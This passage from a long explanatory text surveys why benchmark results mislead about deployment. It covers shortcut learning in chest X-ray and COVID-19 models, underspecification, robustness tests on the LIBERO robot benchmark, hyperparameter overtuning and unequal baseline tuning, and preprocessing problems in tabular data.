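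The pooled figure was misleading because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH scans. More than nine in ten of the pooled pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, while about four in five of the other scans came from NIH. Ranking the scans by source alone, with every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, gave an AUC of 0.861.

Such a rule is useless within a single hospital. When Zech and colleagues scored the same network on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. So its performance in Indiana was no worse than at the hospitals that supplied its training data, although the Indiana estimate is imprecise because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia.

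Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell which hospital a scan came from, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced its answers highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have been enough to hide the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH scan were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

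They then tested whether a difference in pneumonia rates would lead a network to use this information. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
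| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on the balanced set scored lowest on the training hospitals and highest in Indiana. A developer choosing among the five networks by their internal scores would have picked the one that scored lowest in Indiana. The hospitals, the number of patients and the overall rate of disease were the same for all five, so these results are strong evidence that the networks relied on the hospital's identity.

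Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't rule out this kind of shortcut. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency-department scans with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

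Some shortcuts would pass even a test at another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the model might score well at all of them and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

The COVID-19 pandemic led to thousands of new models for reading chest scans. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington built a model representative of dozens of published ones, then made hundreds of versions of it. The models performed worse on new datasets, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

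To find out why, the researchers first used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. Because saliency maps are only suggestive, the researchers also used generative networks to make negative scans look positive and positive scans look negative. The altered scans usually fooled the original models. Swapping the written text between a positive and a negative scan confirmed that the models depended on the text. The university's Allen School (2021) also lists the patient's position as a shortcut.

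Shortcuts like these arise easily when one institution supplies the positive scans and another the negative ones, because anything that identifies the institution then predicts the disease. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution contribute both.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test whether one property, such as sharpness, separates the positive scans from the negative ones. These networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A negative result rules out only the properties tested. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason so few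 radiology models were fit for clinical use a year into the pandemic.

### Underspecification

In the X-ray experiment, networks that used the shortcut had higher internal scores, but in other cases the good and bad models have the same score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently elsewhere, and arbitrary details of training determine which one a developer gets.

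One of their illustrations is a standard epidemic model in which the unknowns are the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. A model with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ fits the early data as well as one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, because both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infected at once in the first model, compared with 4.5% in the second.

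Neural networks have millions of adjustable values, which leaves far more room for such ties. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting values and other chance elements of training. The researchers then ran a stress test, which measures performance on inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness, in this case heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs.

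| Test | Mean accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on the pixelated photographs as on the ordinary ones, and a copy's score on the ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones. Underspecification explains these differences between copies, but not why every copy's score fell, by 56 points on average.

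Models with nearly equal benchmark scores can perform very differently on other tests. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Both sentences in a pair contain the same words, so a model that only compares words gets the answer wrong.

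Underspecification and shortcut learning are different problems, though they can occur together. In the earlier example, the shortcut was 10 points more accurate on the benchmark, so successful training runs would all tend to adopt it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They cite a skin-cancer model that used the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have relied on information missing from the picture, so a model had to use the ink to be as accurate as possible on those data.

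Now suppose the intended feature is also 95% accurate, in the benchmark and in deployment. A model that follows either cue scores 95% on the benchmark, and chance may decide which one it follows. Its accuracy in deployment is then 95% if it follows the intended feature and 50% if it follows the shortcut. In this case a developer could have the better model without giving up any benchmark accuracy, but would need a different test to identify it.

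The two problems overlap when the seed determines how strongly a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and all agreed closely with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The researchers also measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

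### Robot policies on LIBERO

LIBERO is a popular benchmark in which a simulated robot arm carries out tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Developers use it to test control systems called policies. Most are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many policies succeed in more than 90% of attempts.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with objects moved too little to notice. They built a version with larger changes, and success rates above 90% fell to 0% in some settings. When they removed the bottle of salad dressing that a policy was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movements as before.

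Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven conditions separately. The table shows success rates for two of the policies they tested.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Noise in the images | 76.7% | 79.4% |
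| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting position | 37.2% | 6.6% |

A policy can appear robust to new wording because it makes little use of the words. OpenVLA-OFT seems to cope fairly well with reworded instructions, but when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, its success on LIBERO's object-picking tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero.

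Newer policies have closed much of the gap on LIBERO-Plus. The best of the ten existing models that Fei and colleagues compared scored 69.6% overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a new policy that scores 98.2% in the original setting, and *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites 85.7% for π0.5, the successor to π0.

Progress on LIBERO-PRO has been less even. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds 93.0% of the time with reworded instructions and 71.9% with altered objects, but only 18.1% with changed positions and 21.5% with changed tasks. On changed positions and instructions together, *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports average success rates of 11.0% for π0.5 and 45.0% for its own policy.

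Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, explain this pattern by whether a change requires the robot to move differently. The old movement still works with new wording or a new colour, but swapping two objects requires a new one. They tested π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, another recent policy, and both did better on every change that kept the old movement valid than on any change that required a new one. They also corrected how LIBERO-PRO passes instructions to a policy, so their scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

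*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark, tested 17 policies. Their success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% under normal conditions. When conditions changed before the task began, their average success rates ranged from 33.9% to 71.2%, and every policy dropped by at least 25 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to rote memorisation, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* notes that the failures alone don't establish this cause. Chen and colleagues watched what π0.5 did in 381 attempts at altered tasks. It carried out a behaviour from training in 69% of them, and its movements became incoherent in only 4%. When they swapped two objects and then also shifted them, the arm followed the wrong object to its new position, so the policy was using its cameras to guide the arm to the wrong target rather than replaying fixed coordinates.

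At least one policy does use the positions it perceives to choose its target. The policy in *RageVLA* (2026) succeeded in 96.5% of object-picking attempts, both in LIBERO's original layouts and with positions swapped. Its developers then fed it false positions, giving each detected object the position of another. Success fell to 21.5% in the original layouts and 3% in the swapped ones, as expected if the policy acts on what it detects.

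### When the data fit both rules

People often describe a shortcut as the model's mistake. But sometimes the training data give a model almost no reason to learn the intended rule. Let $v$ be the camera view, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The conditional entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction remains once one has seen the scene. If nearly every training scene comes with only one instruction, this is at most some small number $\varepsilon$, and *APT* (2026) derives

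$$0 \le H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \le H(\ell \mid v) \le \varepsilon$$

The difference between the first two entropies is the extra training loss the best possible policy incurs by ignoring the instruction. If $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, ignoring the instruction adds almost nothing to the loss. *LangForce* (2026) makes the same argument. *APT* adds that the policy without language is simpler, so training tends to produce it.

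*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports behaviour in actual policies that fits this account. The policies carried out the task they had learned for a scene even when given a new or empty instruction. They followed new instructions more often after the researchers removed the familiar task's object.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in LIBERO's demonstrations, where each instruction nearly always goes with similar movements. A policy could fit the demonstrations either by finding the named object and reaching for it or by recalling the movement that goes with the instruction. More of the same data didn't help. Whether the researchers used a quarter of the demonstrations or all of them, success with swapped positions or changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the familiar tasks.

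They then added demonstrations in mirrored or shifted scenes, where the same instruction required a different movement, and trained on the matching versions together. Success with swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, success with objects in unfamiliar positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40, with the same number of demonstrations.

But the new data had to make the difference visible. In one early attempt, the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24% because the policy could no longer rely on the instruction alone and had no clear visual cue to use instead.

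When two rules fit the training data equally well, the model's design can determine which one it learns. The star-and-moon network learned position because each of its units was connected to the whole image. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have taken that shortcut. Both designs could have passed the random test, so a developer would have needed to test them on pictures with the objects in new places to see a reason to choose between them.

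## Why tuning on a benchmark makes results fragile

Developers usually choose a model's design and hyperparameters by its benchmark score. Newer methods tend to have more hyperparameters. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) counted 16 in DQN, a 2013 algorithm that learned to play video games, and 41 in DreamerV3, from 2023, leaving out choices about the size and shape of the networks. Settings that score best on one dataset may do poorly on another, and sometimes they scored best on the first only by chance.

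### The tuning loop

Tuning usually goes like this:

1. The developer chooses a search space, meaning which hyperparameters to vary and how far. It might include learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1.
2. A search program picks a configuration, which is one value for each hyperparameter, and trains a model with it.
3. The program scores the model on the validation data.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then keeps the configuration with the best validation score.
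5. The developer runs the winner on the test set and publishes the result.

Some programs pick configurations at random. Others use Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from earlier scores where better ones are likely to be.

If the program tries configurations $c_1, \dots, c_T$ and $\hat{V}(c)$ is the validation error of configuration $c$, the loop returns

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c \,\in\, \{c_1,\dots,c_T\}} \hat{V}(c)$$

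Choosing the configuration with the best $\hat{V}$ can go wrong in two ways. First, $\hat{V}$ is a noisy estimate, so the chosen configuration may have scored best by chance. Second, $\hat{V}$ estimates the benchmark risk $R_B$, so even a perfect estimate would identify the configuration that is best on the benchmark, which may perform badly in deployment.

### Selection noise and overtuning

Suppose a developer tries 100 configurations that all have a true accuracy of 90%, and scores each on 1,000 validation cases. Each score has a standard error of about 0.95 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will on average be 2.5 standard errors too high, at about 92.4%. The average excess is 1.5 standard errors for 10 configurations and 3.2 for 1,000.

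In practice the excess is smaller, because developers score every configuration on the same cases and similar models tend to fail on the same ones. If the errors in any two scores have correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

A fresh test set corrects the published figure, since the winner will score about 90% there. It doesn't correct the choice. When the configurations really do differ, noise can make the program replace a good one with a worse one that happened to do well on the validation set. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. They measure it against the progress that the search had made:

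$$\text{relative overtuning} = \frac{\text{test error of the final choice} - \text{lowest test error of any leader}}{\text{test error of the first configuration} - \text{lowest test error of any leader}}$$

A leader is a configuration that had the best validation score at some point in the search. If the first configuration has a test error of 20% and a later leader reaches 15%, tuning has gained 5 percentage points. A final choice with an error of 16% loses 1 of those 5 points, so relative overtuning is 1/5, or 0.2. If the final choice has an error of 21%, relative overtuning is 1.2, and the developer would have done better not to tune. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe.

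They calculated this ratio for searches from seven earlier studies. About 60% showed no overtuning, another 10% lost less than a tenth of their gain, and about 10% overtuned severely. These shares leave out the 38.5% of searches in which no leader improved on the first configuration by at least 0.001, because the ratio is unstable when the gain is near zero. The omitted searches include any in which the first configuration was the best leader, so tuning could only do harm or make no difference. The share of all searches that ended worse than they began could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

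One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches overtuned and more than 15% did so severely. To find out why the rate varied, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 random searches on ten two-class problems. Using 5,000 labelled cases instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by 47%. Repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many different splits of the data, cut them by 38% compared with a single validation set. The odds were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method built from decision trees, as for a linear model.

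Their estimates also separate how much the score is inflated from how much accuracy is lost by choosing a worse configuration. For the linear model with 500 cases and a single validation set, validation accuracy was about 3 points too high, but the chosen configuration was only about 1.1 points worse than the best one tried. With 5,000 cases, the inflation falls to about 0.5 points and the loss to less than 0.1.

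*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) extends the idea of overtuning to preprocessing choices and reports that there is no agreed remedy. Setting aside extra data for the final choice can make results worse because it leaves less for the search. But overtuning seems to be mainly a problem of small datasets, and even heavy reuse of test sets in Kaggle competitions has caused little overfitting. These studies all compare validation and test data from the same source, so they measure noise but not the mismatch between benchmark and deployment.

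### When the best settings move

One study lets readers compare the two problems. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned small language models on two text collections, Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

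They retrained their best configurations with new random seeds to see how much luck had helped. Chance variation between runs was worth about 0.4 or 0.5 points of perplexity, and the winners' original validation scores were only about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. Using the wrong dataset's settings cost far more. These are their results on Wikitext-2 for models with 10 million parameters:

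| Model | Settings tuned on | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 83.2 |
| LSTM | Wikitext-2 | 69.1 |
| NAS | Wikitext-2 | 75.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | Wikitext-2 | 79.5 |

The LSTM, a 1997 design, ranks last with the borrowed settings and first with its own. The 14.1-point difference is more than 25 times the variation between seeds. Borrowing settings was also normal practice, since earlier results on Wikitext-2 came from models tuned for Penn Treebank.

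How much a developer loses when the best settings move depends on how quickly performance falls away from the optimum. Let $s$ be the base-10 logarithm of the learning rate and $s^*$ its best value. Near the optimum, the error is roughly

$$\text{error}(s) \approx e_{\min} + k\,(s - s^*)^2$$

where $e_{\min}$ is the lowest error and $k$ is the curvature. If new data shift $s^*$ by $d$ and the developer keeps the old learning rate, the error rises by $kd^2$. A small $k$ gives a flat optimum and a large $k$ a sharp one. Take two made-up methods whose lowest possible errors stay the same on the new data:

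| | Method A (flat, $k = 0.5$ points) | Method B (sharp, $k = 8$ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the benchmark, after tuning | 10% | 9% |
| Error if the best learning rate doubles | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Error if the best learning rate rises tenfold | 10.5% | 17% |

Method B wins on the benchmark, but it loses its lead once the best learning rate changes by a factor of more than about 2.3. A paper's benchmark table would show only the first row. To see the rest, a reader needs a sensitivity curve, which plots performance against the hyperparameter. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends such curves because settling on a version for deployment should be easy if the curve is flat but might be hard if it has a narrow peak.

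In practice, a benchmark score can change sharply with the learning rate. LoRA adapts a large language model with little compute by training small matrices added to it. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA averaged 55.23 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, at the lowest learning rate tested and 79.66 at a rate of 0.0001.

### Sensitivity across environments

Researchers have studied shifts in the best settings most closely in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward in an environment such as a game or a simulated robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) reported that PPO, a widely used algorithm, scored 2,790 on a simulated hopping robot with one size of policy network and 61 with a larger one. The other settings stayed at their defaults, and Henderson and colleagues suggest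 that the larger network may have needed different ones.

They also ran another algorithm ten times with identical settings but different random seeds, and split the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the two groups' average learning curves was statistically significant. A comparison based on a few runs can therefore show a difference between two methods that perform equally well.

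Adkins and colleagues measured how much PPO depends on tuning for each environment. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters, which makes 625 configurations, on five simulated robots. With 200 runs of each configuration and six modified versions of PPO, the experiment took more than 4.3 million runs. The best settings for ordinary PPO were different for every robot:

| Robot | Reward for random actions | Policy learning rate | Value learning rate | Weight on longer-run returns |
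|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.7 |
| Halfcheetah | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Hopper | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Swimmer | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.9 |

It matters that environments have different best settings only if a single configuration used in all of them would do worse, so Adkins and colleagues define sensitivity as the average score with separate tuning for each environment, minus the average score of the best single configuration. Suppose one configuration scores 0.9 and 0.3 in two environments, another scores 0.4 and 0.8, and a third scores 0.7 in both. Separate tuning averages 0.85 and the best single configuration, the third, averages 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.15.

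The modified versions of PPO rescale some of the quantities used in training, which many researchers had expected to make tuning easier. Three of the six versions raised performance, but all three also raised sensitivity, and in two of them sensitivity rose more than performance. Part of the apparent progress therefore came from greater reliance on tuning. The exact figures depend on the choice of environments. These five robots are fairly similar, and a more varied set might well show greater sensitivity.

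In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) required each of four algorithms to use one configuration across six small environments. They scored each run by the share of all runs in the same environment that it beat. Compared with tuning for each environment separately, using one configuration lowered the score by almost 0.4 in some cases. One algorithm looked reliable when tuned separately but did worse than random actions in two environments with the shared configuration.

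Patterson and colleagues also simulated 10,000 papers that tuned the algorithms separately for each environment. With three runs per configuration, 54% of the papers put the four algorithms in the wrong order on one environment and 47% did on another. With 30 runs, the figures were still 14% and 22%. Choosing one configuration for all six environments gave the right overall order every time, even with three runs, because averaging over environments cancels much of the noise.

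A much larger study suggests that the choice of settings usually affects scores more than the random seed does. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets of recorded behaviour. In 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. So developers often had a fairly broad range of good settings to find, but the most important hyperparameter often changed from one dataset to the next.

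### Claimed advances under equal tuning

If researchers carefully tune their new method but compare it with an older one that uses borrowed settings, gains from tuning look like gains from the new method. Several groups have checked for this by giving old and new methods the same tuning budget.

Melis and colleagues used the same automatic tuner on the LSTM and two newer language-model designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, with about 1,500 trials for a typical model. In earlier papers on Penn Treebank, the newer designs had reached perplexities of 65.4 and 64.0 at around 25 million parameters, while the best LSTM of similar size had reached 69.0. After equal tuning, the LSTM did best at 58.3, followed by NAS at 59.7 and the highway network at 62.2. They couldn't rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already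 tuned it more thoroughly. On a third dataset, the LSTM and the highway network were nearly level.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested seven kinds of generative adversarial network (GAN), a model in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. They tried 100 random configurations of each kind on each of four datasets, then retrained the best configuration 50 times. Most kinds could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and a "bad" kind given a lot of tuning could beat a "good" kind given little.

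Lucic and colleagues concluded that no kind of GAN consistently outperformed the non-saturating version from the original GAN paper. Their results favor the newer methods slightly more than this conclusion suggests. WGAN had a better average FID (a measure of distance from real images) on all four datasets, though its lead ranged from 0.1 on handwritten digits to 13.7 on celebrity faces.

In metric learning, a network learns to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search and face recognition. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, gave 14 methods 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation each, with four-fold cross-validation in every round, and then trained each winner ten times. They counted how often an image's nearest neighbour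 belonged to the same class:

| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the 14 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 68.1% (contrastive loss) |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Unequal tuning was only one reason for the exaggerated claims. Some papers compared a new method on a stronger network with old methods on a weaker one, and many copied low baseline scores from a flawed earlier implementation. Most had no validation set and tuned on the test set, so even step 5 of the loop gave no independent check.

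The same thing has happened recently with large language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training, with ten alternatives. Earlier papers had claimed that alternatives could train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Many of those papers had used a popular training recipe for their AdamW baseline, and changing only the recipe's learning rate made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

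*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that four newer LoRA variants peaked at about the same level as plain LoRA after thorough tuning. One variant needed a lower learning rate in every case, so comparing it with plain LoRA at a shared rate would have been unfair to one of them.

New methods sometimes keep an advantage, as WGAN and the best optimizers did. But if a method's gain came from tuning on the benchmark, users who adopt it without repeating the tuning have little reason to expect the same gain.

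### When retuning is possible

Engineers don't have to keep the benchmark's settings. Retuning a system for each new use is normal practice, and it often works. Retuning on Wikitext-2 recovered all 14.1 points that the LSTM had lost. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), settings tuned for perpendicular parking also worked for diagonal parking but failed for parallel parking until the researchers changed the learning rate and several other settings and trained for longer.

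Retuning need not take thousands of trials either. Omi and colleagues found that most of the improvement came in the first 25 to 50 trials on the continuous-control tasks they tested, such as moving a simulated robot. The rankings of the algorithms took more trials to stabilize, but that doesn't matter to a developer who has already chosen one.

Retuning requires a way to score each configuration under the new conditions, which for a classifier means labelled data from the place where people will use it. Hospitals could tune Epic's second sepsis model because they had records of past patients and their outcomes. With few labels, selection noise becomes a problem again. On 200 labelled cases, a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the best of 100 equally good configurations could look about 5 points better than it is.

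Sometimes developers have no labeled data from the setting where the system will be used. A company might sell one fixed model to many customers, or the correct answers might arrive only months later. A robot maker cannot safely try hundreds of bad configurations on a real machine among people. When the future tasks are unknown, a problem described in the parking study, there is nothing to tune on. Developers must then choose the settings using the data they have. The test suite DomainBed therefore treats the rule for choosing settings as part of the method.

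Patterson and colleagues simulated a similar situation by tuning algorithms on two randomly chosen environments and testing them on all six. Even with 100 runs per configuration, the algorithms' ranking varied widely depending on which two environments were used for tuning. On a simulated lunar lander, settings chosen on other environments were likely to do worse than random actions.

A developer who can't retune may therefore do better with a method whose best score is lower but whose performance is less sensitive to its settings. Lucic and colleagues narrowed their search to hyperparameter ranges that had worked on one dataset. Those ranges carried over well to the other datasets for the non-saturating GAN but less well for WGAN. WGAN scored better after a full search on each dataset, so the choice between them depends partly on whether the developer will be able to run a full search.

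## Preprocessing and feature-rich data: the evidence from tables

In a data table, each row describes one case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a feature. Before developers can tune a model on the table, someone has to choose the columns and convert their values to numbers. Industrial tables often have far more columns than benchmark tables, which gives a model more information but also more ways to fail.

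### Why extra features can hurt

An irrelevant feature has no real relation to the label, yet in any particular set of rows the two will be slightly correlated by chance. With $n$ rows, such correlations have a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.1 for 100 rows. The more features a table has, the likelier it is that one of them lands several standard errors from zero, just as trying more configurations makes a lucky score likelier. Among $p$ irrelevant features, the largest correlation is roughly

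$$|r|_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}}$$

| Rows | 20 irrelevant features | 1,000 irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

These values are slightly high. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) derived the full distribution in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, and their result suggests replacing $2\ln p$ with $2\ln p - \ln\ln p$. For 100 rows, that gives 0.22 with 20 irrelevant features and 0.34 with 1,000. A useful feature with a true correlation of 0.3 would usually stand out among the 20, but at least one of the 1,000 would probably look better. Such an outcome generally requires many more features than rows, according to *Impacts of high dimensionality in finite samples* (2013).

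Models that combine features can fit data by chance much more closely than any single feature can. Fan and colleagues took gene-activity measurements from 90 people and tried to predict one gene's activity from 47,292 other measurements. A standard selection method chose 25 of these, and predictions from a regression on the 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. But if all 47,292 had been irrelevant and independent, the best one alone would have had a correlation of about 0.46. A search that kept adding whichever feature best explained the remaining variation would have passed 0.92 well before the 25th. Real gene measurements are correlated with one another, so chance fits would be less close, but the 0.92 is still weak evidence that the 25 matter.

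Using irrelevant features makes predictions worse on new rows. Suppose an analyst fits an ordinary linear regression with $p$ irrelevant, normally distributed features, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome. The expected squared error on new rows is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

With 100 training rows, 10 such features raise the error on new rows by about 11%, 50 double it, and 90 make it 11 times as large. In the same three cases, the error on the training rows falls to 90%, 50% and 10% of $\sigma^2$, so the model appears to fit better even though its predictions on new rows are worse.

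Chance correlations disappear on any fresh rows, including a random test set, so the errors they cause already lower the benchmark score. They therefore don't by themselves create a gap between benchmark and deployment performance. The exception is a form of leakage in which someone chooses the features using all the rows, including the test rows.

Features that do predict the label throughout the benchmark can cause more trouble in deployment. *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* points out that an unimportant feature can correlate strongly with the outcome because it is associated with an important one. A patient's ward number, for example, might track the severity of the illness until the hospital reorganises its wards. Each extra column could be another such shortcut.

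### Preprocessing that suits only one dataset

Many models work best when all columns have a similar range, so developers often subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The finished system keeps using the means and standard deviations from the training data. Suppose a system is trained at a hospital that records creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A second hospital uses micromoles per litre, in which an ordinary result is about 88. The system converts that result to (88 − 1.0)/0.3, or 290 standard deviations above the mean.

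Recalculating the mean and standard deviation at the second hospital would fix the units, but it can also erase real differences between patients. If the second site is a kidney clinic with a mean of 1.6 in the original units, a typical patient there would get a scaled value of 0, the same as a typical patient at the first hospital. Recalculating is right only when the difference comes from how the hospitals measure rather than from their patients, and it may not be possible to tell which from the numbers alone.

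Missing values can distort scaling too. *Beyond IID* (2026), which assembled a benchmark of 142 tables, reports that many datasets used numbers such as 999 or −1 to mean "missing". In a column of ages with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, replacing 1% of the entries with 999 raises the standard deviation to about 95. A ten-year age difference then shrinks to about a tenth of its proper size after scaling. A developer who handles 999 correctly can still miss −1 in another dataset.

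Categories must be converted to numbers before a model can use them. If a developer numbers the transport types in one city alphabetically, bus is 0, car is 1 and train is 2. In a city that also has bicycles, numbering them the same way makes bicycle 0 and bus 1, so the model treats buses as cars. If the developer keeps the old codes, bicycles have no code. Developers usually add an "unknown" category, but the model learns nothing about it if no training row belongs to it.

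Even column names can differ, as with "serum creatinine" and "creatinine level" (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*, 2026). Some newer models take column names as input so that they can treat such columns as related.

Identifier columns, such as customer or hospital numbers, can look useful in a benchmark. If hospitals 13 to 20 happened to have sicker patients, a decision tree may learn that a hospital number above 12 means high risk. Under a random split, that rule works on the test set because the same hospitals appear there. But the tree would also rate patients at a new hospital numbered 21 as high risk, even though the number has nothing to do with their health.

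### Industrial tables in TabReD

*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks to check how closely academic tables resemble industrial ones. It found leaks in 11. In a bike-rental dataset, for example, researchers had split the rows at random, so models trained on the hours around the one whose demand they had to predict. Thirteen datasets were untraceable, or synthetic with no account of how they were generated. Twenty-five weren't really tabular data, including some that were images flattened into rows of numbers. Among the datasets without such problems, 53 might have drifted over time, but only 15 had the timestamps that a temporal split requires.

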